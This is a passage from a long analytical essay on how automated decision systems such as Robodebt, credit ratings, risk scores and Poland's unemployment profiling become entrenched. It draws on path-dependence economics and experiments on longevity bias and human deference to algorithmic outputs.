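Two women took their cases directly to the Federal Court in 2019. After Madeleine Masterton sued, officials recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato's debt also shrank to almost nothing, but the government had already taken her tax refund, and she claimed interest on it. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and the court made its order by consent, so even the case that ended Robodebt produced no contested judgment. The government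 eventually refunded or cancelled unlawful debts for more than 400,000 people.

People who knew about the averaging objected, so this was not acquiescence. In English property law, use that continues despite objections would count as use by force. But a lawyer who searched published rulings in 2018 would have found little sign of a dispute and might have concluded that the practice was settled.

### Validating an old calculation

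Australia's Parliament treated another unlawful calculation differently. Until December 2020, when a payslip covered days in two benefit fortnights, officials used a method called income apportionment, which spread the pay evenly over the days on the payslip. The law at the time required them to count income in the fortnight the person earned it. A cleaner who earned $1,400 in one week and nothing in the next could appear to have earned $700 in each. If the two weeks fell in different benefit fortnights, both payments could be wrong. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, this method used real payslips and short periods, so the errors were usually smaller, and some favored the claimant.

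The Ombudsman concluded in 2023 that the method had been unlawful. By then the government had used it for many years, and correcting every old debt would have required payslips that many people no longer had. In 2025 Parliament passed a law that made the past calculations valid and set up a scheme offering affected people up to $600 each.

Supporters could point to the cost of recalculating so many small amounts, much as the judges in 1962 wanted a stable frontier. Critics objected that people lost the right to dispute debts that had been unlawful when the government demanded them. At least seventeen years of routine use had not made the method lawful. Parliament had to pass an act to do that, an example of the retrospective validation that Suber found in Hart's theory. The act validated a method of calculation for past cases and gave no computer system authority over future ones.

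### Disputes that produce no judgment

In each of these episodes, a specific legislative or judicial act gave an output its legal standing or denied it. Parliament repealed section 69, and Australian legislators wrote the deeming provision and validated income apportionment. Judges ruled on Pintarich's letter and SCHUFA's scores. None of them held that an automated system had gained authority because officials had followed it for a long time. The English presumption comes closest to that idea, since it rests on general experience that machines usually work, but it applied to Horizon from the start, as it would have to any new system.

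Court judgments are a poor guide to how often officials defer to machine outputs. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the figures against them, and many people repaid their Robodebts without appealing. A claimant is more likely to sue if she knows that software was involved, has lost enough money to justify the trouble, and can find a lawyer. Westminster Brief reports that, in the Lords debate on computer evidence, one peer recalled a witness telling a parliamentary inquiry that the technology mostly involved "high-volume data that is mostly about poor people".

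Agencies can also settle the strongest cases, as the Australian government tried to do with Masterton's, which makes the published record look more favorable to them than the disputes were. The welfare department might never appear in that record, because the letter carries the officer's name and claimants have no reason to ask about a score.

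## Path dependence and the rising cost of reversal

A practice can last for decades without a ruling, a statute or anyone's approval if ending it has become too expensive. Economists first studied such path dependence in markets with increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so an early lead tends to grow.

### Arthur's urn

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall suggested that if rival firms had increasing returns, the one with the best early start would take the whole market. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, nobody could say which firm that would be. In the 1980s Arthur, also an economist, proposed that small random events could determine which firm won.

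The political scientist Paul Pierson illustrates Arthur's idea with an urn in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. One run might begin like this:

| Draw | Color drawn | Chance of that color | Balls afterwards | Red share |
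|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/2 | 2 red, 1 black | 67% |
| 2 | Red | 2/3 | 3 red, 1 black | 75% |
| 3 | Black | 1/4 | 3 red, 2 black | 60% |
| 4 | Red | 3/5 | 4 red, 2 black | 67% |

The first draw moved the red share by 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a draw moves it by less than one point, so the share settles down. But a new run from the same two balls may settle at a different share. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, shows that every final share is equally likely at the start. Her formulas imply that red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority after a single red draw, and an 81% chance after the four draws in the table.

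A head start has this lasting effect only if each step reinforces itself. Mailler also describes an urn in which every draw adds balls of both colors in certain proportions. That urn always ends up split about 37 to 63, even if it starts with a million red balls and one black one.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) applied this reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It showed that a market can become locked in to one technology, that nobody can reliably predict which one, and that it may not be the best. Pierson lists the four conditions that Arthur thought produce increasing returns, and the welfare department's risk score meets all of them to some degree. It was expensive to set up, and staff get better at using it. It becomes more useful as other agencies connect their records to it, and everyone plans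 around it because they expect it to stay.

The same subsidy or rule therefore has more effect early than late. AI regulation may often miss that early period. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping of AI governance documents which found that regulators concentrate on systems that are in use or soon will be. The paper argues that by then, earlier design choices have had effects that are difficult to undo.

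### Was the QWERTY keyboard a mistake?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes developed from 1867. Its metal letter bars jammed when a typist struck neighboring ones in quick succession, so Sholes kept rearranging the keys. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling machines that used other layouts and did not jam.

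Then typists learned to type by touch, using a method developed around QWERTY. Firms bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most firms had. Changing a keyboard became cheaper for manufacturers, while relearning became more expensive for typists. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists, and by about 1905 the main rival manufacturers offered QWERTY too. David called QWERTY "the wrong system", partly because US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that typists who switched to a layout by August Dvorak recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

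In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they retold their findings for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had calculated the QWERTY group's progress differently from the Dvorak group's, which cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the Navy's experiment himself. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

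Newer research also counts against the idea that the layout was an accident. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that in a book by Mark Twain, letters on adjacent bars follow one another 146 times with QWERTY and would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY therefore suited Sholes's machine very well, though this advantage mattered much less once the mechanism changed.

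David's claim that QWERTY was inferior has held up badly, but the 1950s test supports his claim that switching became expensive, since trained typists lost weeks of work by changing layouts. Galbraith and Kay point out that people can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software but rarely do. Experienced typists would still have to relearn, so this is weak evidence about whether another layout would have been better for beginners.

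Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that persistence alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. An early choice that lasts may be as good as any other, or it may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. The market has failed only if people could have recognized and achieved something better at a cost worth paying. They thought such failures were rare because investors can profit by backing a better product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory experiments to look for markets stuck with an inferior product and found none.

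### Why politics is harder to reverse

Pierson accepted that Liebowitz and Margolis had a point about markets but argued that it applies little to politics. An entrepreneur with a better product can raise money and sell it, but nobody can patent a better welfare system and collect the profits. A badly run department also does not lose its claimants to a competitor.

Public bodies also lack a simple measure of success such as profit. A firm notices when sales fall, but a welfare department may not know whether fewer payments mean less fraud or more mistakes. Pierson adds that people tend to absorb information that confirms their picture of a complicated system and filter out the rest. Politicians bear the burden of a change now, while the benefits often arrive after they have left office. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on "some other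 guy's problem" when an adviser urged him to tackle Social Security's long-term finances.

Lawmakers often deliberately make institutions hard to change, to constrain their opponents or to make their own promises believable. Those who hold authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their favor, so a small advantage in power can grow.

Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it moved to the metric system. Pierson considers this a modest exception, because the change was fairly easy and the main difficulty was getting people to make it together.

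### Credit ratings: from opinion to rule

Credit ratings in the United States started as private opinions and became part of the law, and Congress later tried to remove them from it. John Moody, a financial publisher, began grading railroad bonds in 1909 and sold his grades to investors, who could ignore them.

Bank regulators gave bond ratings legal consequences during the Depression. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or better at cost but required them to write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Moody's and its competitors neither sought nor received a public office, but a bank that disagreed with their ratings could no longer act freely on its own judgment.

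In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted new rules that let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term it did not define. Its staff accepted the three leading agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, largely because the market already used them. A newcomer then needed national recognition to gain the status, but had trouble winning recognition without it. The SEC admitted a few more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. Meanwhile, Congress and other regulators copied the term into rules on mortgage securities, pensions and money market funds.

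By then the agencies mostly charged the companies whose bonds they rated. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that they were selling "regulatory licenses", because the rules barred some investors from buying bonds without a good grade. On his account, the agencies could prosper even if investors learned little from their grades.

The 2008 financial crisis tested regulators' reliance on credit ratings. Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of those it rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Because the rules depended on ratings, a downgrade could force a regulated firm to raise capital or sell the securities at the worst time. The agencies defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment.

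The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. A related provision exposed rating agencies to greater liability if a bond's offering documents quoted them, so those firms refused to be quoted. But SEC rules required documents for many bonds backed by car loans and similar debts to disclose the ratings, and new public sales stalled almost at once. Within days, the SEC told Ford's lending company that it could leave the ratings out, and the SEC later extended this relief indefinitely.

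Regulators removed most of the references, but slowly. In 2012 bank regulators replaced the old test with a requirement that banks judge for themselves whether a borrower can repay. The SEC removed ratings from its requirements for money market funds in 2015, and from a rule on trading during securities offerings only in 2023.

Removing the references did much less to change the habit of relying on ratings. Banks may still consult them in making their own judgments, and many private investment contracts still refer to them. Congress's order did not bind state insurance regulators, who continue to use ratings for most bonds. After the crisis, those regulators had replaced ratings for mortgage securities with loss estimates from the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock. When the Federal Reserve set out to buy corporate bonds in the 2020 pandemic, it required most issuers to have been rated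 at least BBB− or the equivalent before the program began. The three big agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings, according to the SEC's reports.

### When withdrawal stops paying

Reversing automation can also become more expensive each year inside a single office. Suppose a welfare department has 20 investigators who can judge a claim without the automated score. After the department automates casework, two of them leave each year and it does not replace them. Recruiting and training a new investigator costs $60,000. Each year of automation also adds $30,000 to the cost of converting the records back into a form people can use.

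Now suppose manual work would be better all along, by $130,000 a year after paying salaries, because investigators wrongly suspend fewer people. If the department looks five years ahead, going back is worth $650,000. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the break-even rule, which is that a switch pays only if the gain, discounted for time, exceeds the switching cost. Leaving out discounting for the moment, the figures are:

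| Years since automation | Investigators left | Cost of restoring manual work | Net gain from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 16 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| 3 | 14 | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 | 12 | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 10 | $750,000 | −$100,000 |

After five years, the department keeps a system it would reject if it were choosing today. The score has not improved, and nobody has decided that the system should stay. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, keeping it at that point is not a mistake, because rebuilding the team has a real cost. Letting the investigators go was the avoidable mistake, if someone could have seen at the time that withdrawing the system was worthwhile.

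The result depends heavily on how far ahead the department looks. At a 5% discount rate, the five years of gains are worth about $563,000, and withdrawing is no longer worth the cost after four years. A manager who expects to leave in two years and counts only the gains until then would withdraw in the first year or not at all. Someone who looks ten years ahead would still withdraw after eight years.

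Real costs would rise less evenly, and might jump when the last investigator able to train newcomers retires. Cheaper programming could reduce the cost of converting records, but it would not replace the investigators' experience. As with typewriters, the equipment may become easier to change while the skills become harder to restore. The department could then replace its vendor fairly easily but be unable to return to human judgment, so automation would be more firmly entrenched than any particular program.

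### From entrenchment to recognition

A practice is entrenched if it is hard to remove, and recognized if people think it is entitled to stay. The QWERTY keyboard layout is entrenched, but nobody would reprimand a colleague for using another layout. A newly elected mayor has recognized authority from her first day, but voters can remove her at the next election.

Entrenchment can lead to recognition when people rely on a practice. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. Suppose landlords start accepting tenants because the department's score has cleared them, and a housing agency bases its own checks on the same score. Removing the score would disrupt plans they made in good faith. An official who used to defend the score as convenient can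 now defend keeping it as fair to those who rely on it, and new staff who have never worked without it may assume it is the proper way to decide. Someone drafting a new rule might then refer to the score just because everyone uses it.

Something similar happened with credit ratings. Regulators wrote them into rules because banks and investors already used them, and the SEC made national recognition the test for a rating agency's official status. The rules gave people more reason to rely on the ratings, which made the ratings harder to remove from the rules.

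People can rely on a system without recognizing its authority. After 2008, many depended on credit ratings while thinking poorly of the agencies. Reliance is also a better argument for a gradual exit than for permanence. The landlords need notice and perhaps a transition period, and the department can provide both without keeping the score permanently. Courts sometimes give reliance legal weight, but an administrator can take it into account without treating it as a right.

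### What one history cannot prove

David admitted that his keyboard story was "simply illustrative" and did not show how much of the world works that way. Caution is also needed because a record of outcomes may not reveal whether early events affected later ones. If someone picks a coin's chance of landing heads at random, anywhere from 0 to 100%, and never changes it, early tosses have no effect on later ones. Yet a record of those tosses has exactly the same statistics as a record of draws from Arthur's urn, where early draws affect all later ones.

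Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, proved a much more general version. For any model in which success comes from a fixed underlying quality plus luck, another model makes identical predictions but has success depend on past results instead. Collecting more records of the same kind therefore does not help to tell the two models apart.

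Three rating agencies may therefore have dominated for so long because the rules locked them in, or because investors found their ratings more useful than the alternatives. A history of market shares can't show which explanation is right. The texts of the rules help by showing that regulators gave ratings legal force, but they don't show how large the agencies would have become without it. Similarly, a department that has kept using the same score for ten years may be stuck with it, or the score may be good.

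To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the early steps while keeping the system's quality the same. A state could choose at random which of its welfare offices adopt a scoring program first, give the others the same program several years later, and then let each office decide whether to keep it. If the early adopters kept it more often, the likely reason would be their extra years of use.

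## Experiments on long-standing practice and deference to machines

Psychologists test whether people approve of something because it is old or because it is good by describing the same thing to everyone and changing only its stated age. Other researchers have tested how far people defer to a machine's output. Long use alone would give an automated system authority only if people went from noticing that it has lasted to thinking they ought to follow it.

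### Is older better?

In 2009 the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall published five experiments on what they called existence bias, a tendency to treat something's mere existence as evidence that it is good. For example, participants rated an existing state of affairs more highly than an alternative, and found a form more attractive when they read that it was more common.

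The same researchers then tested whether age adds to this preference. The University of Arkansas's *Longer is Better?* describes five further studies, most of which ruled out an explanation left open by the one before. In the first, participants compared two possible degree requirements. The researchers chose at random which was already in force and for how long, and participants rated the existing requirement higher the older they thought it was. But people may fear losing what they have, so the second study offered no choice. According to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students read that acupuncture had existed for 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years, and the older they were told it was, the more highly they thought of it.

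That could be sensible, since a treatment that does nothing might not last for 2,000 years. So the researchers turned to things whose age is weak evidence of their quality. They showed 29 students an abstract painting dated either 1905 or 2005, and the students who saw the earlier date liked it more. People who thought a live oak was older also found it more beautiful. In the last study, everyone tasted the same chocolate, and those who believed the brand had been on sale for 73 years thought it tasted better than did those who believed it was a few years old. When asked why, people mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned the brand's age. An officer with the same bias might sincerely say that she trusts an old score because it is accurate.

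The sample sizes that Pacific Standard reports are small. With 29 people in two groups, a difference has to be about three quarters of a standard deviation to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a small study that reaches it will often overestimate the effect. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the five studies. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four classic tests of a related bias, the preference for an option already in place, and found it in three.

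The effect of age also depends on who is judging. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change favored long-standing or common things, while people who welcome change rated the same things lower. An office full of people who welcome change might therefore think less of a program because it is old.

Liking a painting is also very different from thinking it has a right to anything. In *Implications of Longevity Bias for Explaining, Evaluating, and Responding to Social Inequality*, Blanchar and Eidelman studied legitimacy more directly and found that people who more readily equate age with goodness are also more likely to see social inequality as legitimate. But this is a correlation between attitudes, and a generally conservative outlook could produce both.

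### The age of a technology

The experiment closest to the case of software used aerogel, an ultralight material that few people have heard of. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, told some participants that aerogel was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. The first group rated its effect on society more favorably, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In three further studies of real technologies, people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude toward it.

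Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, repeated the aerogel experiment with 396 people and found a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from −0.10 to 0.30, so her result is consistent with both no effect and the original effect. About one in six of her participants already knew of aerogel and may not have believed the date.

If the original effect is real, it depends on whether a technology was there before the person, not on the technology's age. The equivalent in the welfare department would be an officer's start date. An officer who joined after the program arrived might accept it more readily than a colleague who remembers working without it. Staff turnover could then raise acceptance faster than the passage of time does.

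Newness also appeals to people, however. *The innovation bias* reports four preregistered experiments that tracked people's hand movements while they chose between options such as a car and a self-driving car. The movements leaned toward the newer option. A vendor might therefore win more support by calling its product the latest AI than by saying how long it has been in use.

### Zucker's point of light

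In 1977, the sociologist Lynne Zucker tested whether a judgment lasts longer once people connect it with an official position. She used an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. There is no right answer to how far it seems to move, so people rely heavily on what others say.

Each participant heard estimates from someone secretly working with the experimenter. In one version, this was just another person. In a second, participants were told to think of themselves as members of an organization. In the third, the other person also had a title, "Light Operator". Zucker then checked whether participants passed the estimate on to newcomers, kept to it later, and gave it up when someone else pressed a different figure on them. The estimate held up best on all three tests when it came from the Light Operator, and worst when it came from someone presented as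 just another person.

Reviewing this and later work, Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, concluded that practices of this kind pass easily to newcomers, last without further justification and strongly resist change. She also argued that punishing people for departing from a practice tends to weaken it, because a penalty implies that there are attractive alternatives. This complicates using reprimands as evidence of recognition. If a manager has to rebuke officers for ignoring the score, the practice of following it may not yet be secure.

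Zucker listed a rival explanation for her result, that participants may have thought the office-holder was better informed. They could reasonably have assumed that a Light Operator knew something about the light. They also had nothing to check the estimate against, whereas a welfare officer can open the file. The experiment most closely resembles an office where nobody opens files any more and new staff learn from colleagues that a score above 80 means fraud.

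### Following a machine into error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

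| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestions were right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no reason to pay for senior staff. But even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestions were wrong.

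Training people about AI does not eliminate their deference to it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose and let them consult answers from the chatbot model GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received answers with errors planted in three cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other half, whose answers had no planted errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which also gives users less practice at catching them.

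Both experiments measured whether people followed the output, not whether they thought it was entitled to settle the matter. Neither tested whether deference grows as a system gets older.

### What a recommendation does to a judge

Kentucky's 2011 bail law allows a closer look at judges' motives. Before it took effect, judges could already be told whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, with data on about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013.

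In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected cost of two choices and demands money bail if

*p*<sub>d</sub>*c*<sub>d</sub> < *p*<sub>m</sub>*c*<sub>m</sub>

The left side multiplies *p*<sub>d</sub>, the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, by *c*<sub>d</sub>, the harm to the judge's reputation from keeping someone there. The right side multiplies *p*<sub>m</sub>, the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or gets arrested again, by *c*<sub>m</sub>, the blame that the judge then faces. If the left side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame from 5 to 2, the right side falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the same defendant without money bail, even though the judge thinks he is no safer than before.

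After the new law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. If recommendations only conveyed information, the law should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level. Some of the rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required otherwise, but Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright still found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognized as low-risk without a tool.

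McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright's explanation that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that some judges thought they ought to do what a statute recommended, whoever got the blame. Either way, the judges were deferring to the legislature, which had decided what should follow from each score.

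Kentucky's recommendation went against a judge's natural caution, because a released defendant who commits a crime makes the news and a harmless one who stays in jail does not. The welfare officer's caution gives her a reason to follow a recommendation to suspend a payment. If she pays a flagged claimant who turns out to be a fraud, the file will show that she had been warned, whereas a wrongly suspended claimant may never come to her manager's attention. She could follow the score for years to protect herself, without believing in it.

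### Courts where deference faded

Kentucky's judges deferred less over time. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright's data end in 2013, before most of that decline. The abstract of Megan Stevenson's study, in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), reports that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased, which may be one reason judges returned to their old habits.

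Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found a similar pattern in felony sentencing. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In both settings the tool's influence shrank as it aged, the reverse of what a simple longevity bias would predict.

Some tools never gained much influence. When a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the output of a pretrial tool in randomly chosen cases, the judge's decisions hardly changed overall. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool. It attributes this partly to county customs about the reports that judges already received before sentencing, so an older practice helped keep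 the new tool from gaining influence. The study also criticizes researchers who assume without evidence that officials rely on predictive tools uncritically.

Ignoring a tool is sometimes a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The child protection workers who declined to investigate some high-risk families did better than these judges.

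Judges may also be unusual because they have high status, long experience and a tradition of independence, and they don't work through a long list of cases each day under a supervisor. The fading in Kentucky is good evidence that deference need not grow with time, but weak evidence about junior staff in a busy office.

### Do people think a machine may decide?

Surveys and laboratory studies of the public have found both reluctance to rely on algorithms and a preference for their advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion." In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation" after finding that participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm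 than when they thought it came from a person. The two findings are compatible if people trust algorithms at first but lose trust when they see errors. In that case, a long record would increase trust in a system whose mistakes stay hidden, such as the fraud score, and reduce trust in one whose mistakes are obvious.

Being willing to take advice from a machine is different from thinking it has the right to decide. In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked people to judge different ways of making EU policy. Respondents rated decisions by algorithms alone as the least legitimate. But they rated a mixed arrangement, in which politicians used algorithms, about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and the results. A welfare department that puts an officer's name on every letter looks like the mixed arrangement, even if an algorithm's score determines the outcome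 in nearly every case.

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) is the most detailed work on companies' algorithms. They showed people short scenarios and varied how important the decision was, what data the algorithm used, what safeguards applied and how things turned out. People considered a decision more legitimate when the outcome was good. Notices and impact statements generally made no difference. The chance to appeal made bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but most of that benefit vanished if the algorithm relied on something arbitrary or offensive, such as the day of the week or a person's race. The scenarios did not test whether years of use would change people's judgments.

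Evidence about deference to today's chatbots is limited, despite their popularity. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) distinguish looking something up from delegation, in which a person acts on an AI system's answer in a consequential matter with little checking or thought of their own. They point out that most studies measure people's intentions, willingness or reported use, and that few observe what people do when something important depends on the answer.

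### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested the whole chain, and no well-known study seems to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether more time in service raises an automated system's perceived right to decide when its accuracy stays the same. The longevity studies varied age but measured liking, the automation studies measured deference but did not vary age, and the surveys covered legitimacy but not age. In the courts, the tools did get older, but crime, politics and the judges changed too.

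Researchers could run a basic, inexpensive test by describing a program that scores benefit claims and telling half of the participants that it has been running for one year and the other half that it has been running for fifteen. Both groups would read that the software has not changed and that auditors recently checked 10,000 of its decisions and found 92% correct. Without the audit, participants could reasonably prefer the older program, because longer use would suggest more evidence that it works.

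Participants should say separately how accurate they think the program is, how much they like it, and whether an officer who departs from it should have to justify herself. Only the last question is about recognized authority. If participants rate older programs as more accurate despite the audit, they are treating survival as evidence of quality, roughly as Burke did. If they rate older programs as no more accurate but more often say that an officer should have to justify departing from them, age is adding authority that perceived accuracy does not explain. Other participants should read the same story about a panel of human experts, to show whether any effect is specific to machines.

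Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Smiley and Fisher found. If the true effect is as small as Wu's estimate, they would need nearly 1,600.

A second experiment could borrow Zucker's chain of newcomers. Participants would act as benefits officers and decide claims with the help of a score. After each round, a new person would replace the longest-serving member and learn the job from the others. The researchers would tell some groups that the score was a program's suggestion and others that it was the department's finding. They would also plant known errors among the scores to test whether participants caught them. If later members caught fewer errors than the first members had, and criticized colleagues who departed from the score, repetition and turnover alone would have produced both deference and acceptance.

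An afternoon laboratory experiment still can't adequately reproduce the effect of years of office work. The random, staggered rollout that could test for lock-in would help here too, if the state asked officers in the early and late offices the same questions. The state would also have to record which officers had left in the meantime, because those who objected most to the score might be among them.

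## What deployed systems show

No experiment has followed an office over several years, but some public bodies and companies have released figures on how people treat an automated system's output in their daily work. The most common figure is the override rate, which officials have given for an employment service, a prison system and a police database. In each case, staff almost always left the output unchanged.

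### Poland's job centers

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, based on 24 questions. The program filled in eight answers from existing records, a counselor filled in the rest during an interview, and the program added up the points. About a third of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile, which cut them off from most training and subsidized jobs, and they could not appeal.

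Counselors could change the result but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), cite ministry data showing that counselors accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first six months. More than half of them never changed one.

Accepting a profile was also much easier than changing it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that a counselor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and that the software warned her that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counselor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes.

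The counselors did not necessarily agree with the results they accepted. In 2019 the researchers surveyed staff at 190 job centers and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. Nine percent never corrected it, 24% usually left it unchanged, and only 18% always corrected it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of staff called the tool useless in their daily work, yet for many of them the computer's result was final. The tool had de facto control, but staff gave it very little recognition as an authority.

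The low override rate also understates counselors' influence over the profiles, because a counselor who chooses the answers has less need to override the result. The questionnaire asked why a person had trouble finding work, but homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. Some counselors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the program calculated. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's mental limits, such as automation bias, and neglected the policies, workplaces, professional norms and technology around them.

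Near-total acceptance by staff did not protect the program. Counselors could not accept it on behalf of the people they sorted. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, won a court case in 2016 that forced the ministry to disclose the algorithm. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the program's legal basis in 2018. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, add that the Supreme Audit Office found the treatment of the third profile discriminatory. The government dropped the program in 2019.

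### Spain's prisons and police

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff answer 10 questions about a prisoner, or 43 in the full version, and a formula rates the risk that he will reoffend, fail to return from leave, or hurt himself or others. Euronews (2024) reports that the tool was originally meant for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders, and later spread to the general prison population. A judge decides on parole, but Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, calls it the centerpiece of the process that leads to a parole petition.

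How often staff change the rating is uncertain. Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reported that Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan prison service, put it at 1% of cases in an interview with the newspaper El País. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Camps said that staff and algorithm agreed in 95% of cases, "if not more", which would mean changes in up to 5%. Some agreement is built in because staff supply most of the answers the formula uses. Castillo told Pascual that people who judged prisoners from the same 43 items were about as accurate as the tool.

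Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who led RisCanvi's design, told Pascual that the tool must work internally if prisons were still using it after 12 years, and that no crisis had cast suspicion on it. This argument applies Burke's presumption to software and has the weakness Burke's critics would expect. Camps confirmed to AlgorithmWatch that nobody outside the administration had audited the tool in its first 11 years.

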